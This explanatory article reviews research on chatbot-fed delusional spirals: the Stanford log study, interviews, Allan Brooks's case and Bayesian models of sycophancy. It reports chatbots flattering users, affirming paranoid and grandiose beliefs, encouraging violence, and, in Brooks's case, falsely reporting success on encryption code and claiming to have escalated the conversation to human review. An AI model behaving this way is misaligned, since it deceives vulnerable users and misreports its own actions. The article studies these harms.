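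The baseline is probably too high, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. The formula assumes that romantic messages are scattered at random, but they come in clusters. It also treats all three messages as the chatbot's, but after a user's message the chatbot usually writes only two of the next three. With two messages, the baseline for romance would be 38% instead of 52%. Correcting either problem would make the increase look larger.

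The baseline could make the chatbots look more responsive than they were, because it pools all 19 participants and romantic messages were concentrated among a few of them. For example, suppose two users have logs of equal size. One user's chatbot is romantic in 90% of all three-message windows and the other's in 10%, whatever the user has just written, so the pooled baseline is 50%. If only the first user ever sends romantic messages, the chance of a romantic reply after one is 90% and the odds ratio is 9, even though the user's message has no effect on the reply.

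A romantic message surely has some effect on the chatbot's reply, since a chatbot continues the text it is given. But the 7.4 figure combines that effect with how much more romantic some people's conversations were throughout. Separating the two would require comparing messages within the same person's log or, better, within the same conversation.

The ratio is also a poor measure of who started the romance. One participant was writing a screenplay and had the chatbot play a recurring character. According to the researchers' summary, the participant developed romantic feelings after the chatbot produced love letters. Every later declaration of love from the participant would count as the start of a window, even though the chatbot had written the first romantic text.

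Some of the link between romance and sentience comes from how the codes are defined. A chatbot that answers "I love you" matches both codes with a single sentence, so the 7.4 and the 3.9 are not independent findings. The link is still meaningful, because a user who is told "I love you" may well take it as a sign that the chatbot is sentient.

Users were less likely than usual to endorse a delusion soon after a romantic message. One likely reason is that the code for delusions leaves out most sexual roleplay. The pattern would also fit the researchers' impression that there were two groups of users, one writing mostly about love and the other mostly about discoveries.

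### Replies to grandiose and paranoid beliefs

The same method could show what chatbots wrote after a user endorsed a delusion. The paper's appendix includes this comparison, but only as one square in a color-coded chart of every pair of codes, with no readable numbers. In the closest published result, Mehta and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that users' delusional messages had a strong but short-lived influence on what the chatbot wrote.

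Neither analysis separates grandiose beliefs from paranoid ones, because none of the 28 codes does. This is a significant gap because the two kinds of belief may lead to different harms. A user who is told they are a genius may waste months on a worthless theory, while agreeing with a user who feels watched may cut them off from people who could help. Stanford HAI's article says chatbots met both grandiose and paranoid ideas with affirmation and encouragement, but no published rates support the comparison.

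Individual messages do show chatbots affirming paranoid ideas, sometimes together with grandiose ones. The chatbot that promised one user heavy recruitment also predicted in the same message that they would be "Monitored (a little)," as if surveillance were a sign of success. The participant whose articles the chatbot dismissed was told that their discovery was important and that this was why they were in danger. In one of the codebook's examples of encouraging self-harm, the chatbot refers to "the watchers" as though they were real.

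Users' affection for chatbots could also feed paranoia. Many participants worried that the company would erase "their" chatbot. A user who loves a chatbot and believes it is a person can see an ordinary software change as killing it. Moore and colleagues judged from the transcripts that beliefs about unique, conscious chatbots at risk of erasure fueled delusions about AI developers, including one participant's belief that OpenAI was committing genocide.

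### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The researchers used the same three-message method to examine how chatbots responded to the 69 hand-verified user messages about suicide or self-harm and the 82 about violence against others.

| What the chatbot did in the next three messages | After 69 suicidal or self-harm messages | After 82 violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% (47) | 59.6% (50) |
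| Discouraged harm | 56.4% (40) | 16.7% (14) |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% (7) | 33.3% (28) |

The paper gives only percentages, so we used its method to work out the counts in parentheses. The researchers added the equivalent of two cases to each sample to keep very small samples from producing extreme rates. For these rare codes, the added cases count almost entirely as ones without the behavior, so 28 out of 82 became 28 out of 84, or 33.3%. The rows overlap because a chatbot can do several of these things within three messages.

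The preprint's text also states, apparently by mistake, that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases. The preprint's introduction and chart put the rate at a third, and the Moore and colleagues summary for the published version gives 33.3% for encouraging violence and 16.7% for discouraging it. The 17% is almost certainly the rounded rate for discouraging violence.

One of the violent messages came from a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend. He wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, and said that if he still wanted revenge after that, he should "do it with her beside you." The reply suggested delaying the violence but also endorsed it, and it treated the girlfriend as someone who had been alive and could return. The chatbot built on the user's idea, much as other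 chatbots built on theories about physics.

The researchers consider it appropriate for a chatbot to acknowledge a user's feelings. They cite evidence that talking about thoughts of suicide or of harming others can help patients, although indulging in fantasies about either may not. A single reply can both acknowledge a user's feelings and discourage harm. The codebook's example of both is a message that pleads with a user who might be thinking about self-harm not to "sit in that alone."

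The decimal places make these rates look much more certain than they are. Even if every message were an independent case, 28 out of 82 would be compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 45%, and 7 out of 69 with about 5% to 20%. But the messages are not independent. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so the violence figures may mostly reflect how chatbots responded to two people.

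The windows can also overlap, so the 28 cases could come from fewer than 28 replies. If a user sends two violent messages with one chatbot reply between them, and the chatbot then answers the second by encouraging violence, that answer falls within three messages of both user messages and counts twice.

The labels on the chatbots' replies add more uncertainty, because the researchers did not verify them individually. If only 3 in 10 flags for encouraging harm were correct, as in the general check of the annotator, about 8 of the 28 cases and 2 of the 7 would be real. The error rate is probably lower here, since a reply to a verified threat is more likely to be about violence than a message drawn from anywhere in the logs. Some of the annotator's mistakes involved messages with no clear connection to a crisis. In one disputed case, the chatbot promised a future ritual for resurrecting a human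 body, and it was unclear whether the message concerned the user's own death.

Labeling mistakes also affect the figures for good behavior. In one message, the chatbot told a user in distress, "I can stay with you right now," and asked them to hold on a little longer. The annotator labeled this as discouraging violence, but the researchers concluded that the danger was to the user. Humans confirmed only 3 of 10 messages flagged for discouraging violence, compared with 7 of 10 for discouraging self-harm, so the 16.7% figure may be too high.

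Most of the chatbot messages flagged for encouraging harm did not follow an explicit threat or statement of suicidal intent. The annotator flagged 106 messages in the logs for encouraging self-harm and 179 for encouraging violence. Each window has only three messages, so the 7 self-harm cases in the table can account for at most 21 of the 106, and the 28 violence cases for at most 84 of the 179. Many of the rest may be false alarms. Others may be replies to users who hinted at harm, because the codes for user messages require explicit statements and can miss euphemisms. The 69 and 82 explicit user messages are therefore the crises that a chatbot should have found easiest to recognize.

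Even with those cautions, the contrast between self-harm and violence is large. The chatbots discouraged self-harm after more than half of the suicidal messages, but discouraged violence after only about a sixth of the violent ones. Developers may have trained their models more thoroughly to respond to suicide, for example by offering crisis lines. The gap could also reflect who sent the messages. If the two people who wrote most often about violence were far into long, delusional conversations, their chatbots may have been less likely to object to anything. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Moore and colleagues' later test, *DelusionEval*, scores self-harm and violence separately, but its headline figures combine them. In excerpts chosen for harmful content, the original chatbots discouraged harm in 25.0% of scored replies and facilitated it in 11.7%.

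A chatbot could discourage harm without helping the user back to reality. The code for discouraging self-harm covers anything from a personal plea to a crisis line referral. Moore and colleagues note that many participants went through repeated crises while chatting, which suggests that phone numbers alone may not be enough for everyone. In the codebook's example of discouraging violence, the chatbot tells the user that they were not made for violence and urges them to choose mercy, but it bases this appeal on their supposed powers: "Hands built to crush steel. Mind built to bend time." The study codes this reply as protective, though it contains the same kind of flattery found throughout the rest of the logs.

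## How did spirals develop over long conversations?

In a table in the Stanford study, Moore and colleagues summarize each of the 19 cases in a few sentences, based on their reading of the logs. These summaries help show how someone got from an ordinary request to a delusion, which can't be seen by counting codes message by message. They include quotations but no dates, so they give only the rough order of events, not how long each stage lasted.

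### Three cases from start to end

The participant who fell for a screenplay character grew attached to it during long stretches of writing, then had the chatbot play it, and developed romantic feelings after the chatbot wrote love letters as the character. None of these requests was strange in itself, since writers often want dialogue or letters in a character's voice. A love letter is normal in a script, even if it would be alarming from an assistant. This makes it hard to identify one message where the chatbot should have stopped.

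One participant claimed to have invented a way to see into the future. In the researchers' account, the conversation first went wrong when the chatbot made a factual error about physics. Someone without training in physics would have had little chance of catching it. The chatbot's flattery came later, when the participant decided to notify space agencies.

In the third case, a participant was brainstorming inventions, and the chatbot encouraged pseudoscientific ones such as "Hair as Consciousness Antenna" and "Healing Resonances for ED." The participant, who reported earlier mental health diagnoses, had an emotional breakdown during the conversations, and the chatbot responded with more flattery. People who brainstorm usually hold back criticism at first and then throw out most of their ideas, but the summary describes no point at which the chatbot helped throw any out.

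Many of the other cases follow a similar path. The person starts with a common chatbot task or topic. The chatbot writes something, such as a love letter, a wrong explanation or praise for a weak idea, that leads to a much larger claim. The person accepts the claim, and both elaborate on it. By the end, the person often believes they have a special role, such as that of a great inventor, a prophet or the partner of a conscious machine.

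The participant who started with career advice followed this path too. The chatbot became this person's main place for "processing" life in general. The topics then narrowed to spirituality and romance, and the wedding plans began soon after. Another participant wrote stories about cosmology, developed a new form of mysticism from them, and asked the chatbot to play a prophet and help write sacred texts. Eventually this person identified the chatbot with one of the beings in the texts.

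### Where the cases differ

Some users did much to steer their conversations away from reality. One asked the chatbot to disregard reality, and the two conversed in obscure metaphors. Another began by discussing mental health issues and eventually gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. In other cases the chatbot did more of the steering. One participant became convinced that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and the chatbot compared them to geniuses and asked them to address it as an AGI, a machine with general intelligence like a human's.

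The cases that began with fiction also differ from those that began with science. A chatbot's false statement about physics is already an error when the chatbot makes it, and a better model might catch it, but false statements are a normal part of fiction. One participant moved from discussing science fiction to believing that they were a character with supernatural powers, and told the chatbot they would stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here." Only the participant's attitude distinguished this sentence from a possible line in the story.

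The delusions affected people's lives outside the chat to different degrees. The researchers list reporting to authorities as a theme in only two cases. Other participants acted on their beliefs only within the chat, including one who believed in "mind-to-mind communication" with the chatbot and ran experiments with it to test the idea. The participant who died by suicide had believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and concluded that they must kill its employees.

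A larger collection of cases suggests that the Stanford logs contain an unusually high share of users who believed they had made scientific discoveries. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports, about half from users themselves and half from relatives, partners and others. Among the 102 reports that described delusions, 46% involved a belief in AI consciousness, similar to the nine of 19 Stanford logs that involved AI sentience. Only 16% involved scientific or pseudoscientific discoveries, compared with nine of 19 in the Stanford logs. The two teams may have defined these themes differently, but a threefold gap is large. Delusions about scientific discoveries may be less common than press coverage and the Stanford sample suggest.

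All these summaries share a weakness because their writers already knew the outcome. A reader who knows that someone came to believe a chatbot was sentient will notice the early remarks that point that way and pass over the hundreds that don't. The Stanford team could have reduced this problem by plotting each participant's codes over time, but the paper contains no such plots.

Moore and colleagues report where each participant's longest conversation falls in their chat history, on a scale from 0 to 1, but they don't say whether 0 is the oldest conversation or the newest. In 10 of the 11 logs with timestamps, the longest conversation falls in the first half of the scale, and in four of those it falls in the first 6%. If 0 is the oldest, these people had their longest conversations early on, which doesn't fit a steady build-up to a very long final chat. If 0 is the newest, the same numbers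 fit that build-up well.

### Carrying a persona into the next conversation

A spiral that lasts for months continues across conversations, and the chatbot may lose the text that shaped its character whenever a new one starts. Moore and colleagues found that participants designed elaborate rituals and coded messages, some to preserve "their" chatbot and others to check that it was still the same one.

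One participant used the greeting "the wave is fleeting" to confirm the chatbot's identity. A language model can give a convincingly mystical reply to a greeting like this even without access to the earlier conversation. The test would therefore rarely fail, and each success would look like proof that the same being had returned. This participant's conversations became increasingly ritualized, and the person came to believe that the chatbot was building them a special new AI system.

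One participant engaged in repeated sexual roleplay with a chatbot and wanted its personality to persist despite its safeguards, so they pasted a ritual message into one chat after another. The chatbot wrote the message, which described the persona as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed," and the participant kept revising it. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and told the participant, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

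A much simpler explanation for what the user saw is that a pasted character description works as an instruction. The model continues the conversation in that character's style, just as it would write like a pirate if given a description of one. The revisions probably strengthened the effect. If the user kept only the wordings that brought the persona back most vividly, each version of the message would produce the persona better than the last. To the user, this could easily look like a mind becoming more awake.

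ChatGPT's memory feature may also have carried earlier conversations into new chats automatically. OpenAI introduced memory across chats in February 2025 and turned it on by default, according to the New York Times article in DT Next. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the newspaper that a fresh chat was therefore "actually not fresh." Reports of delusional chats seemed to rise at about the same time, according to the article. This is weak evidence that memory contributed, because press attention and the number of ChatGPT users were also growing. The Stanford logs don't resolve the question either, because the researchers removed the hidden messages that could have shown what the software inserted.

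### What nine users remembered

The Stanford log study coded messages but did not measure how strongly users believed what they wrote, so evidence that their beliefs grew stronger has to come from close reading or from the users themselves.

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. The team recruited them from an online community for people with such experiences and began the 60- to 90-minute interviews in November 2025. The same team's conference poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), gives a total of fifteen participants by April 2026, but the findings cover only the first nine.

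Participants' accounts of how their conversations began match the log summaries. They often started with practical tasks, such as productivity or creative work, and drifted into emotional support, roleplay or intensive collaboration. One described a "resource tool" that eventually turned into "some emotional venting." Those who formed romantic attachments had not originally planned to.

As the spirals deepened, many participants worked with the chatbot on subjects such as quantum physics, cryptography or metaphysics. Few people can check answers in these fields, and some participants came to treat the chatbot as an "intellectual authority." At least one was drawn less by the subject than by recognition, and called the chatbot a "shortcut to being remembered," and to being seen and discovered. Another recalled that "the Tao was speaking directly to me" and that there was a job to do.

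Participants also described rejecting the concerns of people around them, including their families. Some publicized their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. They lost sleep and money, and their relationships suffered. In the larger collection of 185 reports, 16% mentioned loss of sleep and 41% loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognized that something was wrong. The true rates could be higher, because people writing a short report may leave such things out.

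The interviewees called the end of the spiral "the break." One said, "I was just wrong." Some people kept using chatbots after giving up the belief. One intended to continue because they were so useful for work, and another tried to get the chatbot to help analyze the spiral.

The interviews aren't a fully independent check on the logs, because many of the same people took part in both studies. They probably also make recovery look more common than it is. Everyone interviewed already described the experience as a spiral, and someone who still believed in their discovery would be unlikely to volunteer.

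### Allan Brooks's three weeks

We can follow Allan Brooks's case in much more detail because he shared his transcript with the New York Times and then with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that the transcript is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, roughly 11 for each of his.

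Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years, for recipes, a worry about his dog and advice during his divorce. He asked his question about pi on May 6, 2025, after his son showed him a video about it. The discussion moved to physics, and he remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful." Toner, who reviewed the transcript, identified this as the point where ChatGPT shifted from straightforward answers to flattery. By midnight, eight hours after the first question, Brooks was asking whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy."

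DT Next reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time. He also asked for proof, and ChatGPT tried to use his formula to break standard encryption. It wrote real programs at first, but when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks didn't have the expertise to notice, so the false result looked like confirmation.

If the false result were true, it would mean that the world's computer systems were in danger and that Brooks had a duty to warn people. He emailed security professionals and government agencies with messages that ChatGPT had drafted. Only one person answered, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable." A grandiose belief had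 led to a persecutory one, and the only new evidence was that most of the emails had gone unanswered.

Over the three weeks, Brooks averaged more than 14 hours a day with the chatbot. He skipped meals, slept less, and neglected his job. Unlike the interviewees who dismissed worried relatives, he was encouraged by his best friend, Louis, who told him early on, "You might be onto something!" and followed the developments like a TV series. So we can't attribute all the reinforcement in this case to ChatGPT, although Louis was mostly reacting to what it had written.

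The silence that had fed the fear of surveillance also made Brooks doubt the discoveries. He asked ChatGPT whether the whole thing could be a hallucination, and it answered, "The work is sound." He then asked Gemini, which put the chance of its being true near 0%. Even then, ChatGPT admitted that the discoveries weren't real only after an extended argument.

James, the support group moderator who had tried to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, also needed something from outside the conversation, in his case the article about Brooks, in which he recognized himself. He had kept his project secret so that OpenAI wouldn't find out and shut the chatbot down, and his friends knew only that he was excited about some work with AI. When he texted them the article, they replied along the lines of "Oh, sorry, man," according to Michigan Public.

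Adler's most surprising finding is that ChatGPT made false claims about its own abilities after Brooks had given up his false belief about mathematics. Brooks told ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, and it said it would "escalate this conversation internally." He doubted this and asked whether it was true. ChatGPT insisted that it was, and a few hours later it said that the conversation was "marked for human review." None of this had happened, because ChatGPT has no way to request a human review.

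Even an expert had trouble spotting that second falsehood. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he told Nolan (2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*) that the claims were so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the feature. He had to ask OpenAI to be sure. When Brooks contacted the company's support staff directly, they first sent him advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

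Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to detect sycophancy and related behavior. According to Futurism, they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. These rates aren't comparable to the 37.5% that the Stanford team found for grand significance, because the definitions differ and Adler examined a three-week spiral, whereas many of the Stanford logs cover years and probably include a lot of routine use. Classifiers also make mistakes, as the Stanford team's own check showed, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that OpenAI already had tools that could flag such a conversation.

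### Did romantic messages make conversations longer?

The Stanford study's main statistical result about long conversations is that messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predict that the rest of the conversation will be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues are inconsistent about whether romance kept users talking. In their abstract, they write that romance and claims of sentience "could promote or result from user over-engagement," which is as much as their method supports, but in their conclusion they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations."

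For each code, the researchers fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others. Each message was a separate data point, and the formula was

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (code present) + c × (relative position)

"Code present" is 1 if the message matches the code and 0 if it doesn't. Relative position is the fraction of the conversation already completed. The coefficient b measures how the number of remaining messages differs between messages with and without the code at the same relative position. Because the formula uses logarithms, "more than twice as long" means b is greater than about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

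The difficulty is that a conversation's total length and a message's relative position together determine how many messages remain:

messages remaining = total length × (1 − relative position)

Taking logarithms gives

log(messages remaining) = log(total length) + log(1 − relative position)

The last term depends only on position, which the regression already controls for, though imperfectly. As a result, b mostly reflects the total length of the conversation. The regression therefore shows that romantic messages tend to appear in long conversations, but it provides very little evidence about what happened after a romantic message.

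Suppose one conversation has 400 messages, all romantic, and another has 200, none of them romantic. At the halfway point, they have 200 and 100 messages left. At the 90% point, they have 40 and 20 left. The ratio is two at every position, so the regression would estimate that romantic messages predict conversations twice as long. The estimate would be the same if both users had decided on the number of messages before they started, even though romance would then have had no effect on length.

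Length could also lead to romance. If users and chatbots typically become romantic only after 200 messages, a conversation that ends at message 150 will usually end before any romance begins. Controlling for relative position doesn't solve this, because message 200 is the halfway point of one conversation and the end of another. The control also relies on information that nobody has when a message is sent, since the message's relative position depends on when the conversation will end.

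Differences between people are another possible explanation. Among participants with more than one conversation, each person's median conversation length ranges from 6 to 196 messages. If the people who wrote most about love also habitually had long conversations, b would reflect that habit. The researchers adjusted their error bars for the fact that many messages come from the same person (clustering the standard errors by participant). This rightly makes the estimate less certain, but it doesn't compare conversations by the same person.

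A "conversation" in these data is a single ChatGPT thread, which a user can return to days later. Someone who believes that their romantic partner exists in a particular thread has a strong reason to keep using it, while someone who wants help with emails can open a new thread each time. This is a more specific reason to expect long conversations from users in love with the chatbot. Two people could spend the same number of hours with ChatGPT and have very different conversation lengths.

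Romance may still have prolonged these conversations. People in love with a chatbot are probably more inclined to keep talking to it, and Moore and colleagues cite research in which companion apps used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. A better test would compare conversations by the same person that had all reached, say, message 100, to see whether those with romance by that point went on for longer. Even then, a user's mood that day could explain both the romance and the extra messages. Randomly assigning some people to romantic chatbots would remove that problem, but it would expose them to behavior that researchers suspect is harmful.

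## Why would agreement between a user and a chatbot feed on itself?

People often hear agreement from friends without becoming deluded, so a chatbot's agreement alone doesn't explain a spiral. For a belief to keep growing, each reply has to change what the user writes next, and that message has to bring out more agreement. Researchers have offered two main accounts of how this could happen. One compares the user and the chatbot to two people who share a delusion. The other is a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become certain of something false.

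### A madness shared by two

Psychiatrists use the term folie à deux ("madness of two") when two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the classic form, one person already has the delusion and someone close to them adopts it. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that a person and a chatbot can fall into a similar pattern. They call it bidirectional belief amplification, meaning that the user and the chatbot each make the other more likely to express a false belief. Their theory relies on traits of both the user and the chatbot.

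| Who | Trait | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| User | Confirmation bias | Giving extra weight to information that fits existing beliefs |
| User | Motivated reasoning | Reasoning toward a comforting or desired conclusion |
| User | Homophily | Seeking out people similar to oneself |
| User | Anthropomorphism | Seeing feelings, intentions or consciousness in a machine |
| Chatbot | Sycophancy | Agreeing with users and validating their views |
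| Chatbot | Role-play | Taking on a character that suits the conversation so far |
| Chatbot | Overcorrection | Backing down too easily when a user objects |
| Chatbot | Human-like design | Features that make the software resemble a person |

The loop starts in training, because the people who rate chatbot replies have the biases in the table and reward agreement. When a user then brings the chatbot a worry, it replies fluently and confidently whether or not it is right. The reply can feel like an outside opinion from someone knowledgeable and caring. The user becomes surer of the worry and more attached to the chatbot, and their next message shows both. That message becomes part of the text the chatbot is continuing, so the chatbot moves further toward playing a character who shares the belief.

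Dohnány and colleagues think the risk is greatest for people with existing mental health conditions. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions on little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a companion that never rejects them, and so spend less time with friends who could question their ideas. The role of attachment is less certain. The paper cites a study in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw a chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious was a weaker predictor, so a chatbot might persuade someone who regards it only as a clever tool.

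To test the idea, the researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played a chatbot. Each conversation began with the user worrying that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The users started with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia from the chatbot predicted more in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.374, where 0 would mean no link), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's (0.450).

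The simulation is weak evidence about people, as the researchers acknowledge, because no people took part. Language models adapt to the text they are given, so two copies of one model could easily drift together even if a human user would have changed the subject. The simulation does support the chatbot's part in the feedback loop. Mehta and colleagues later looked for influence in both directions in the real Stanford logs.

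### Agreeing and adding

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) accept the comparison with folie à deux as a metaphor, but point out that a chatbot has no beliefs and that neither side has to start with a complete delusion and pass it to the other. The disagreement is partly about words, since Dohnány and colleagues had already explained that by a chatbot's "belief" they meant its ability to play a character who holds one. But if the two sides build the delusion during the conversation, a theory of spirals has to explain where the new material comes from.

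Augustin and colleagues hypothesize that sycophancy combines with two other chatbot traits in an "amplification spiral," a term they take from people who have been through one. One trait is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. The other is hyperpersonalized generation, in which it creates new content from the user's own ideas and history.

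This account differs from a theory of agreement alone because it includes hyperpersonalized generation. In one reported case, a user asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT claimed to find references to the man's mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol, whereas a merely agreeable reply would have been that the receipt looked suspicious. He had begun with only a suspicion and now had several specific "discoveries" to think about, all connected to his life. The Stanford team also noticed chatbots extending users' ideas in this way.

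The evidence for the separate traits is better than the evidence that they work together. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o as evidence for linguistic alignment. The chatbot adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users' language moved gradually toward the chatbot's. But this is an effect on style, and people can pick up someone's phrases without picking up their beliefs. The psychiatrists present the spiral as a hypothesis and say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

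Dohnány and colleagues attribute users' trust partly to the chatbot's warm, human-like manner, as do Augustin and colleagues. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that trust also grows through everyday use. Someone who gets good help with work or study has a reason to think the chatbot is competent, and may then bring it more personal or philosophical questions. The mathematical model assumes this trust from the start.

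### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, leave out emotion, loneliness and biased reasoning altogether. Their simulated user wants to know whether a single statement is true or false. One of their examples is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulations the true answer corresponds to "safe." Each round of conversation has four steps:

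1. The user states an opinion, choosing at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two relevant facts, such as news items.
3. With probability π (the Greek letter pi), the chatbot gives whichever reply will most increase the user's belief in the opinion just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise, it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
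4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

The number π measures how often the chatbot is sycophantic, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). When it is sycophantic, the chatbot backs up whatever the user has just said, without aiming to convince the user of anything in particular.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

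new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

In the simulations, each fact has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, those chances would be reversed. An alarming fact therefore multiplies the odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and a reassuring fact divides them by 1.5.

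Here are five possible rounds with a fully sycophantic chatbot (π = 1). The user starts out undecided.

| Round | Belief in "dangerous" before | User's opinion | Chatbot's reply | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Dangerous | Alarming | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | Dangerous | Alarming | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | Safe | Reassuring | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | Dangerous | Alarming | 2.25 | 69% |
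| 5 | 69% | Dangerous | Alarming | 3.375 | 77% |

In round 1, the user is equally likely to state either opinion. By round 6, they have a 77% chance of saying that vaccines are dangerous, and the same chance of receiving another alarming "fact" in reply. Each alarming reply strengthens the belief, which makes the user more likely to state it again and receive another. Once the user has received 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones, their odds that vaccines are dangerous are 1.5 to the 12th power, or about 130 to 1. Chandra and colleagues call this level of confidence in a falsehood, above 99%, a catastrophic delusional spiral.

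A less sycophantic chatbot sometimes reports real facts, which favor the truth. If b is the user's belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply is alarming is

π × b + (1 − π) × 0.4

On average, the replies push the user toward the falsehood when this chance is above one half, which happens when b is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π. For π = 0.5, the tipping point is 60%, which the user in the table passed in round 2. For any π below 1/6, there is no tipping point, because even a fully convinced user would receive more reassuring facts than alarming ones.

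### How often the simulated users spiraled

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but some did occur because a run of alarming facts can come up by chance. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and the rate climbed with π to 50% at π = 1. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found rates of 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

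The rate levels off at half because a fully sycophantic chatbot confirms true opinions as readily as false ones. The other half of the users become equally certain that vaccines are safe, with no better reason. Chandra and colleagues write that the outcome at π = 1 depends on the opinion the user first expressed. This is only a tendency, since the user can state a different opinion in the next round. Under the model's rules, users end up believing the opinion they first expressed about 74% of the time.

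Invented facts could mislead people even without flattery, so the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some catastrophic spirals, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot at every value of π above 0. A random error in one round doesn't make the same error more likely in the next.

### Misleading with true facts

As an obvious remedy, a second set of simulations limited the sycophantic chatbot to reporting the true facts it had, but it still chose the one that best supported the user's opinion.

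Each fact has only a 40% chance of being alarming, but the chatbot has two to choose from, so the chance that at least one is alarming is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. A user who keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous will therefore hear alarming news 64% of the time from a fully sycophantic chatbot, and every item will be true. An impartial source would give alarming news 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe. The user thinks the chatbot is impartial and doesn't know about the reassuring items it left out, so they reasonably but mistakenly conclude that vaccines are dangerous.

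Chandra and colleagues found that this restriction reduced spirals without eliminating them. They show most of their rates only as points on a chart, but the model is simple enough to solve directly. The table below gives the tipping points and the chance that an undecided user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood. These chances assume an unlimited conversation, so the rates for 100 rounds are somewhat lower, especially where π is small.

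| π | Tipping point if the chatbot can invent facts | Chance of a catastrophic spiral | Tipping point with true facts only | Chance of a catastrophic spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.8% | None | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | None | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% | 92% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 44% | 76% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 15% |

A truthful chatbot is much safer in this model because it can flatter the user only when one of the two facts available to it suits them. Real chatbots can draw on far more facts about most subjects and would nearly always find one that suited the user, so the model may understate how misleading a truthful but selective chatbot could be.

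### Warning the user

In another version of the model, the user knows the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. They start by treating every value of π as equally likely, then learn about π and the vaccine question together.

The effect of a warning is easiest to see when the user knows that π is exactly 0.5. Suppose this user says that vaccines are dangerous. The chance of an alarming reply is 80% if vaccines are dangerous and 70% if they are safe, so getting one multiplies the odds that they are dangerous by only 1.14, compared with 1.5 for a user who trusts the chatbot. A reassuring reply would shift the odds more, still dividing them by 1.5, because a flattering chatbot would never give one. Twelve agreeing replies bring the warned user to 83% confidence and the trusting user to 99.2%.

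But the warned user can't ignore the chatbot completely, since half its replies are honest and the user can't tell which. Chandra and colleagues found that spirals among warned users were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Spirals declined from 0.6 upward because users could recognize the flattery when the chatbot agreed almost constantly. A chatbot that selected true facts was harder to detect and still caused spirals at high values of π. The researchers compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor can win more convictions by choosing what to investigate, even if the judge knows the strategy.

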